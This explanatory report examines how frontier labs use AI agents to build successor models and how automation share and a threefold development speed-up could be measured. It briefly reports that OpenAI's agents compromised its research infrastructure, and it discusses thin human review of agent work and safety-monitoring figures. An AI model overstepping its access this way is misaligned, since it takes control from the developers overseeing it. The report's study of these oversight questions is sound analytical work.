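# Undisclosed AI work on successor models: how a threefold speed-up in AI development could be recognised

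## How is a new AI model built, and where does AI now help?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each is nearly always working on a successor to its current best model. The core of a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. During pre-training the network learns to predict vast amounts of text, and during post-training it learns to be useful from examples, ratings and practice tasks. Much of the practice is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

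Successor models improve partly because companies use more compute, the computing power needed for training and experiments. They also improve through software progress, which means better methods, data and code that produce a more capable model on the same chips. The two are hard to separate in practice. Nobody knows in advance which new method will work, so researchers have to try many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, points out that these experiments need compute, just as large training runs do. Even rich companies have to ration it. When OpenAI restricted work on a model called Astra in August 2026, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities, Astra's share of the chips fell by 59 percent within a week, and experiments on other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity.

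Until recently people did all the work around these training runs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how this changed at the company. From 2021 to 2023 its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025 they had coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. An agent writes some code, runs it, reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. Agents can now also pass hours of work to other agents. People still tend to set the goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. Users typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

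### From an idea to a model

To say where AI helps, we need a list of the tasks involved in building a model. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks, but its entry for computer research scientists is far too vague to show what happens at an AI company. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a more detailed list, with more than sixty tasks in six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. OpenAI then used these categories in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) to sort what its researchers' agents were doing.

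To see how the phases fit together, suppose a researcher suspects that harder mathematics problems in post-training would make the next model better at reasoning in general.

In this phase, developers decide what to work on, what to continue, and how to divide people and chips among competing ideas. AI does least here. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents at OpenAI wrote in the first eight months of 2026, and Anthropic reports that Claude lags people most in choosing goals.

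Design turns the hunch into a plan that specifies which problems to test, what to compare the results with, how large a trial model to use, and what result would count as success. AI agents have begun to do some of this. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves. However, humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method the agents found did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

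The next step is to write the code and build the datasets. Coding was the first large use of AI in this work and is still the most familiar. At a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, experts from companies, government and academia saw engineering as one of the areas where AI added the most value. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report on that workshop, describes a company employee who used internal AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made alone. In the invented example, an agent could write and check the thousands of mathematics problems.

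Epoch AI divides the work of running an experiment into watching runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the finished system available to its users. Runs crash often, and a crash can idle expensive hardware. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude isolated an obscure debugging flag by testing one setting at a time, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days. OpenAI saw a related change during 2026. Several teams that held regular hours to help colleagues with stuck experiments noticed attendance falling, and one team stopped holding them.

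In the analysis phase, researchers check whether the mathematics problems helped. They rely heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. In SWE-bench, for instance, a model receives a real software project and a real bug report, and succeeds if its repair passes the project's own tests. A benchmark stops being informative once models score close to the maximum, which researchers call saturation. SWE-bench went from scores in the low single digits to saturation in two years. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score so that researchers can compare models from different years. AI helps in this phase too, since companies now use language models at massive scale to grade answers that people once had to grade.

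Finally, the researcher has to communicate the result to the people who will act on it. Epoch AI suspects that some tasks in this phase might disappear, because AI systems that can exchange information in other ways may not need a memo with the key takeaways.

If the gain survives these steps, the method can go into a core training run, the large and costly run that produces the model. An improvement has no effect on the new model until it reaches this run, and a failure at any earlier step can delay it. OpenAI says its people still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In July 2026, they stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the company's latest models intended for release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

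Epoch AI also rated how far AI had automated each task, on a scale from 0 (no use) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and it calls them quite subjective. Anthropic nevertheless adopted the scale for its published figures in September 2026. It had reached level 5 in none of the work it measured, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). Epoch AI also concedes a more serious weakness, which is that the list describes how humans do research. If future systems make progress in a quite different way, a count of automated human tasks would miss it.

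### Models that only the company can use

After training a model, a company still has to test it, build safeguards, work out how to serve it to millions of people at an acceptable cost, and choose a release date. Its own researchers can use the model sooner. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them, and one of Anthropic's charts reflects this practice by placing the label "Mythos Preview (internal access)" before "Mythos Preview".

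An internal model is one that the company that built it uses but has not released. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased models that figured in the findings, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October. The oldest had therefore been finished for at least three months when METR published on November 5.

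Toner and colleagues reason that the delay could grow if automated research becomes important to a company's competitive position, because the company would then have a motive to keep its best model to itself for longer. The delay already affects how progress looks from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once without a lasting change of pace, but that this argument fails once the internal models are included.

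### What "recursive self-improvement" means

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1966), a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term recursive self-improvement. It remained a specialist term until June 2026, when Anthropic's account of its own progress spread it across social media. Good's argument started from a machine already beyond human ability. The present discussion is about how far a more gradual process can go, starting from tools that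 need supervision.

In the strict sense, recursive self-improvement means an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic uses this definition and says it has not reached that point. In a looser sense, the term covers any way in which AI helps to build better AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that something of this kind has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The article that quotes him, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), reports that the leading companies do not share a definition.

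OpenAI distinguishes "progress toward RSI" (recursive self-improvement) from "full RSI", which it does not yet know how to reach safely. Earlier in the year, it had written of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). In March 2026, Elon Musk said of his company xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it". He then clarified that the process was not fully automated, which, taken strictly, contradicts his claim.

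Some researchers prefer a scale to a yes-or-no definition. Scientists in China proposed one in September 2026 that runs from Level 1, where people lead development, to Level 5. Systems near the top can improve the way they improve themselves. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the strict version is nonsense. He told Live Science, for *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), that a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware and test the results exhaustively in real-world settings. His objection has some force against full autonomy, since no agent builds chip factories, but much less against the loose sense. If a company's agents did most of the designing, coding and testing while a few people chose directions and approved the large runs, the company would not meet the strict definition but could still be moving very fast.

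### Four claims to keep apart

Someone might report that an AI company let its models do most of the work on a successor, that progress ran at three times its former rate, and that nobody outside the company knew. Each of these claims would need its own evidence.

One question is how much of the work AI did, measured in lines of code, tasks, working hours or value. Usage records and the six phases are relevant to this question, but they do not establish how fast development is moving, because agents can write nearly all the code while everyone waits for chips.

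Measuring the pace of AI development requires a measure of how capable the models are, a period to compare with, and access to the internal models as well as the public ones. The cause of a speed-up has to be established separately, because a company could triple its pace without help from AI, by buying far more compute or by finding one very good idea. METR took these steps in turn at Anthropic. It first estimated that progress had roughly doubled, then ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and judged that AI accounted for most of the change. Human researchers remained in control throughout, so AI can be the main cause of a speed-up long before anything like strict recursive self-improvement.

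Whether work counts as disclosed depends on who learned what, and when. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. Disclosure can also be partial. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative.

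## When has an AI done most of the work on its successor?

The answer depends on how one measures work. Lines of code are the easiest to count, because software companies already keep records of who changed what. An investigator could also count finished tasks, hours of work or research decisions, or estimate how much of the result would be lost without the AI. The automation share, meaning the part of the work that AI does, can differ widely between these measures even when everyone agrees on the facts.

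Take the invented project from the previous section, in which a researcher wanted to know whether harder mathematics problems in post-training would make the next model better at reasoning. Suppose two people spent two weeks on it with a group of agents, and their records show this:

| Unit | What happened | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Agents wrote 9,000 of 10,000 lines | 90% |
| Working time | Agents ran for 480 hours; people worked 160 | 75% |
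| Tasks | Agents finished 26 of 40 tasks from a general request | 65% |
| Value | Without agents, the same people would have got 60% of the improvement in the same two weeks | 40% |
| Research decisions | Agents made 5 of the 25 choices that changed the project's course | 20% |

AI's share of this project could truthfully be put at 90 percent in a press release or 20 percent by a sceptic.

All of these units have problems. A count of lines doesn't measure their importance, and the 1,000 lines that people wrote might include the scoring rule on which everything else depended. Task counts depend on how finely the work is divided. Splitting each of the agents' 26 tasks in two and leaving the people's 14 alone would raise the AI share from 65 to 79 percent with no change in who did what. With working time, an hour of an agent's running counts the same as an hour of a person's attention, though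 the agent might spend all night repeating a failed test. Decisions come closest to what most people mean by being in charge, but somebody has to judge which ones mattered.

Shares measured by value can add up to more than 100 percent. Removing the agents would eliminate 40 percent of the improvement, and removing the two researchers would eliminate all of it, because nobody would have started the project. The method therefore credits AI with 40 percent and people with 100 percent. Such figures show how much a company depends on its agents, but not how to divide the credit between agents and people.

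*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes further indicators, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour, and how researchers divide their time. If agents took over most of the work, spending on computing should grow relative to salaries. It would also grow if the company trained bigger models, so this indicator should be used alongside others.

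AI also changes which work a company does. For this reason, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless. Anthropic reported that in its 2025 data, 8.6 percent of the tasks given to its coding agent were small repairs and tidying that staff said they would normally put off. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and it is hard to imagine the company assigning someone to that for so long. These fixes would add a great deal to AI's share of the work if they were counted as four years of labour, but almost nothing if they were counted by what people would otherwise have done.

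### What the companies' figures count

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company first released its coding agent. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent covers only lines that went into production. The company considers the lower figure conservative. Its tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it does not credit to Claude include code generated by other software, so people typed less than the remaining fifth.

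This figure still does not measure AI's share of the work on a successor. The codebase includes the software behind Anthropic's public chatbot as well as the company's research tools. The figure also counts lines of code, and Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A figure from September 2026 comes much closer, with Claude leading 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out to track how far AI is building the next version of itself, using a prototype index based on Epoch AI's scale of automation. On that scale, AI "leads" at level 4, where a person only supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3, "collaborates", or above.

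Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude led 26 percent of the work and collaborated with staff on about 90 percent. The 90 percent includes the 26 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the work was at level 3, under close human direction. From the same records for one month, Anthropic could truthfully have given AI's share as over 90 percent, 26 percent or zero, depending on how much independence it required before crediting the AI.

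The company built the index from internal work records, including messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so a decision made in conversation and never written down would probably not appear in it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. For instance, an AI grader might credit an agent with leading a task when a person had already settled the hard part.

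OpenAI measured its agents' work by time and found that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Agents therefore supplied about 76 percent of all hours, human and machine, in August. Before June, their total running time had still been below people's working time. In October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The August and October figures are not directly comparable because calendar days include weekends. If people work five days a week, the October figure comes to about eight agent-workdays per human workday, which would put the agents' share of hours at 89 percent.

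Many of these hours run in parallel. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth at least 16. If a person has 16 agents attempt the same repair for an hour and keeps one result, only one of the 16 agent-hours was useful. OpenAI's statistics also count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

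High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but this is weaker evidence about who made the decisions than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A plan that redirects a whole team can fit in a paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the tokens even if agents did all of it. OpenAI's direct statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence.

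The best-known number from OpenAI's follow-up report of November 2026 is the success rate of agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46 percent of these tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Both rates cover only the tasks that researchers handed to agents, so they do not measure the share of all research work that was automated, though readers can easily mistake them for that share. The company cautions that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate. Success rates could even fall while agents did more of the total work, if people began to give them harder problems.

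Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs and 72 percent of technical questions, but at only 35 percent of assignments to launch a run. The rate was 29 percent for building environments to train and evaluate models, and 25 percent for writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. Grouped by phase, the rates from August to October were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

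The low rates for coding are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 80 percent, because they come from a different company and are measured in different units. An agent can write every line of a program and still need a person to redirect it several times. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September's report involved at least one human intervention.

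OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. The choices were hypothetical, so the answers are rough, but they suggest that staff value the agents at well below the agents' share of the hours.

### Four hard cases

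Suppose agents write all the code for a successor but people choose every experiment, so that AI makes almost none of the decisions. One Anthropic employee described something close to this in the spring of 2026, with humans supplying ideas and models implementing, testing and evaluating them about ten times faster than before. AI could do most of the work on a successor that people designed, just as builders do most of the work on a house that an architect designed.

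People could also approve all of an AI's work but read little of it. Anthropic reported that the average number of human interventions per coding session at the company fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. The improved results suggest that the agents needed less correction; without them, the fall in interventions could equally mean that people had stopped checking. By mid-2026, human review of code had become a bottleneck at the company, and an automated Claude reviewer was reading proposed changes before they could be merged.

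Anthropic's safety monitoring suggests how little people can read at this scale. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. One monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. The system looks for dangerous behaviour, so these figures don't show how closely researchers check scientific results. An approval should count as human work only if the person might have caught a mistake. A company could test this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones. If the approvers pass nearly all the flawed ones, the agents are making the decisions even though people sign off on them.

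An agent might find one training method that produces most of the successor's improvement, while people do everything else. AI would then have done most of the work measured by value, but very little by any other unit. It would be misleading to call this "most of the work", but accurate to call it "a decisive contribution", and it would weigh heavily in any judgement of what caused a speed-up. A milder version occurred during work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. One researcher said that the main idea was their own but that it began to work well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a modification. Without either contribution, the gain would have been much smaller.

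Finally, a model might only generate training data. If it writes a billion practice problems to a recipe that people designed, it has produced nearly all the text in the dataset, but it was a tool for one task among many. An agent would be doing design, building and analysis if it worked out what the successor needs to practise, built the training environments and checked that they teach the right thing. OpenAI's 29 percent success rate for building such environments suggests that agents could not yet do this reliably in October.

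### Is the remaining human part the part that matters most?

Anthropic raises the most obvious objection to its own account of automation. If choosing problems and judging results matter most, a model without those abilities could be a capable assistant but could not drive progress by itself, however much code it writes.

Reports from OpenAI's staff give the objection some support. Pre-training researchers credited people with all the ideas they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, the model released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. Staff also complained that agents lacked "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, and produced sloppy work that needed close checking.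 Expertise appears to matter even when AI carries out the work. In the coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, Claude did more work per instruction when the user knew more about the subject.

Anthropic's first reply is that great ideas arrive years apart. Examples are the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. Between such ideas, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work.

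The reply is persuasive that progress seldom needs a stroke of genius, but less so about judgement, because someone still has to choose which failure to fix and which of many possible repairs should get scarce compute. Choosing well becomes more valuable when there are more ideas than chips to pursue them, and Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The company also argues that development would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste, since each person could direct much more work than before. That may well be true, but it only concerns pace. People would still have to supply the taste, which is the decisive part according to the objection.

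Its boldest suggestion is that taste may be one more skill that models lack for a while and then learn. To look for early signs of this, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

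The improvement between models is informative because they were tested on the same moments. The comparison with people is much less informative, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the person had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The test also covers only the next step in an investigation already under way, and a model that does well at this may not do well at the larger question of which investigations a company should fund.

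In 2026 people still held most of the important judgement, and there was some evidence that models were catching up, though it was narrow. One OpenAI researcher who thought people were better at picking ideas had no confidence that this would last. The importance of human judgement is a good reason to reject the claim that AI was running the development of its successors. But AI could still have been doing most of the work, because human judgement can be indispensable and still take up little of the total effort.

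### A definition with a unit

Work on a successor model can reasonably be measured in the hours skilled people would have needed to do it, which gives credit for long, difficult tasks but not for the time agents spend running. AI has done most of the work when agents completed more than half of it, by this measure, at level 4 or above on Epoch AI's scale.

The count should cover all six phases, from deciding what to try through to communicating the results, including failed experiments, because research needs them. It should leave out work that the company would never have given to people, such as the four years of small fixes. If people approve results but are unable to catch mistakes, their approval should not lower the AI share.

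In the invented project, suppose all 40 tasks would have taken people 400 hours, and the 26 that agents finished would have taken 220. AI then did 55 percent of the work, which is most of it, but made only a fifth of the important decisions. Anyone who uses this definition should therefore report the share of decisions next to the share of hours. Anthropic supposes that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. On that assumption, the AI share of hours could exceed 90 percent while people made every major choice.

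Anthropic's 26 percent is the closest published figure. If the index weights tasks roughly by the time they take, the company was about halfway to the threshold in August 2026. If the figure rose by the same number of points each month for another six months, it would reach about 50 percent in February 2027, though growth from less than 1 percent may not be linear.

AI could speed up a company's development considerably before crossing the threshold, while agents still lead less than half of the work. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

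## Three times as fast as what?

"Three times as fast" can describe how long a task takes, how much a researcher produces, how quickly training methods improve, or how quickly models become more capable. These figures can differ greatly at the same company in the same month. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence and put the company's overall progress at about twice its earlier rate. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the first is about how fast people work and the second is about how fast the models improve.

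### Tasks, researchers, software and models

The simplest kind of speed-up is on a single task. If an engineer now needs one hour for a test program that used to take ten, the speed-up on that task is tenfold. Adding up such savings over a week tends to exaggerate the benefit. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) therefore asked separately about speed, meaning the difference in how long tasks take, and value, meaning what the respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. METR expects the speed figures to be too high, partly because they include small jobs that people would otherwise have skipped. Time savings can also leave out benefits, such as a valuable experiment that nobody would have attempted without AI.

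Uplift is how many times more a person produces with AI than without it, across all of their work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per day to estimate the uplift from coding agents. He calculated that if each line was as good as before and no wordier, standard economic models all give an uplift above two (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

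A tenfold uplift is also different from a tenfold increase in staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its examination of Anthropic.

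Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less computing power a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite an OpenAI finding that image-recognition systems in 2017 needed one-eighteenth of the computing power of 2012 systems for the same results. Efficiency had doubled about every 15 months. At three times that rate, efficiency would have doubled every five months. This method works poorly when a model gains a new ability. Eth and Davidson give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model for conversation, and ask how anyone could measure that improvement.

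The claim that a company is developing AI three times as fast refers to overall capability progress, which comes from both software and compute. The speed-up is the current rate of this progress divided by its rate in a baseline period. If a company's models gained 8 points a year on a capability index in the baseline period and now gain 24, the speed-up is three.

### The arithmetic of a tripling

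At three times the baseline pace, a year's progress takes four months.

Tripling the rate of progress for a full year has a larger effect than it sounds, because AI developers usually measure progress in multiples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives the example of a developer that uses three times as much compute each year while its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these gains increase effective compute ninefold, where effective compute is the amount the old methods would have needed for the same result. At double the rate, the developer would fit two years of progress into one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). At triple the rate, it would grow 729-fold (9 × 9 × 9).

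A developer whose effective compute grew 27-fold in a year, instead of the usual 9-fold, would have made a year and a half of normal progress in that year, which is a speed-up of 1.5. Someone could mistake this for a threefold speed-up because 27 is three times 9.

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from software. Suppose software and compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. For the total to triple, software progress has to run five times as fast:

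0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3

In Anthropic's example, compute would still triple during the year, but algorithms would have to become 243 times as efficient instead of three times. This result depends heavily on the share of earlier progress attributed to software. If that share was two-thirds, software progress would have to be four times as fast, and if it was one-third, seven times as fast.

The uplift of researchers probably has to be larger still, because they need chips to test their ideas and AI does not give them more chips. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiments are equally important. To multiply software progress by some number in this model, a company has to multiply its researchers' output by the square of that number. Cotra estimates that software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to two to three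 to allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, which gives an uplift of four to nine.

Under the same rule, tripling overall progress would take an uplift of about 25. If a company's researchers were each three times as productive, its software progress would be only 1.7 times as fast and its overall progress about 1.4 times as fast. Cotra adds that the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace, because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. She guesses that the uplift at Anthropic is now around ten, but considers that figure very uncertain.

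### How the baseline changes the answer

Suppose a company's models gained 8 points on a capability index in 2023, 12 in 2024, 16 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. Nine of the 30 points came in the last three months, which is a rate of 36 a year. The company could report any of these speed-ups:

| Present period | Compared with 2025 | Compared with the 2023–2025 average | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
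| All of 2026 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Last three months of 2026 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Every figure in the table is correct. The comparison with 2025 best shows whether something has changed recently, but it understates AI's effect if agents were already helping in 2025. The comparison with 2023 avoids this problem, although much besides AI assistance has changed since then. A three-month average picks up a change of pace early, but a single strong model can dominate it. If that model had been ready a few weeks later, the last quarter of 2026 might have looked unremarkable.

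METR's finding about Anthropic shows how loosely people describe baselines. METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* described the company as about twice as fast as a year earlier, but also quoted METR's comparison of the past year's benchmark gains with those between October 2023 and October 2025. Cotra's baseline is the twelve months before October 2025. Each comparison gives a speed-up of about two, which makes sense only if the pace was fairly steady before October 2025. According to Infobae, METR warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. In that case, a longer baseline would give a smaller speed-up.

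The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. When METR added newer, unreleased models, the figure rose to 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This figure comes from a capability index covering tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the improvement in messier work. METR's broader estimate was about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so a tripling was at the top of that range.

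Epoch AI ran into a different problem when it looked for acceleration in public data from 2023 onwards. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. Two separate trends fitted them best, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The rate of progress might therefore have tripled already relative to ordinary models, without AI doing any of the research, yet not have risen at all relative to earlier reasoning models.

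All these comparisons are with the past. One can also compare the present pace with what it would be today if researchers had no AI tools. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as in 2024, but without AI it would have slowed to 80 percent of the 2024 rate because good ideas had become harder to find. Progress would then be 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, although it had only doubled since 2024. If the company had greatly increased its spending on chips, AI could instead account for only part of the speed-up. A comparison with the past is easier to check, because nobody can observe the company without its AI tools, but it doesn't show what caused the change.

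### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's policy deals with this difficulty by using both kinds of baseline. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the company reaches its threshold for AI that can automate research if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic defines this as twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, and also twice the fastest sustained rate it has observed without them. A sustained rate has to cover at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend will lead to further acceleration.

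This definition is more exact than Anthropic's 2025 version, which set the threshold at the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Under the newer version, the company can also act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed.

A tripling would normally be well past this threshold, but not on every baseline. If AI contributed little to the invented company's work before 2026, and its 2025 models count as a sustained run, its fastest earlier rate was 16 points a year. Its full-year gain of 30 points in 2026 would then fall just short of a doubling. Yet the same company could truthfully announce that progress in the last quarter was three times the 2023–2025 average. A tripling that came entirely from more chips would also not count under Anthropic's rule. Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold is disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from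 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement, both measured against 2024. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. This level is defined by uplift, and it is a much smaller change than a tripling of progress. If the assistant doubled each researcher's output, which seems generous, Cotra's rule would imply software progress about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast.

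The Critical level is much higher. It requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or generational improvements in one-fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, if it took only four weeks. That step would take 20 weeks at the 2024 pace and almost seven weeks at three times that pace, so a company that had tripled its progress would still be well short of this level. The framework requires only stronger security at the High level, but at the Critical level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

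Under the half-and-half assumption, software progress would have to be nine times as fast as before to produce a fivefold speed-up. A superhuman research scientist would also be enough on its own to reach OpenAI's Critical level, but this condition is hard to apply. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework offers no criterion for telling such a system apart from existing models that are superhuman at narrower tasks. The essay also objects that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. Outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's biological and hacking abilities, but none tested self-improvement. The fivefold rule is less vague, although OpenAI would still have to decide what counts as a generation.

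The company may change these levels. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have a comparable level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress over historical rates. A tripling would surely count as substantial.

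### Forecasts of a tripling

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey about the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple. They questioned eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting tournaments. METR (2025) asked for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

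This definition compares two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later one with the algorithms available when the earlier one was developed. The team would have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute would have grown fourfold. No single benchmark can compare models as different as those of 2018 and 2024, so the survey's comparison relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value.

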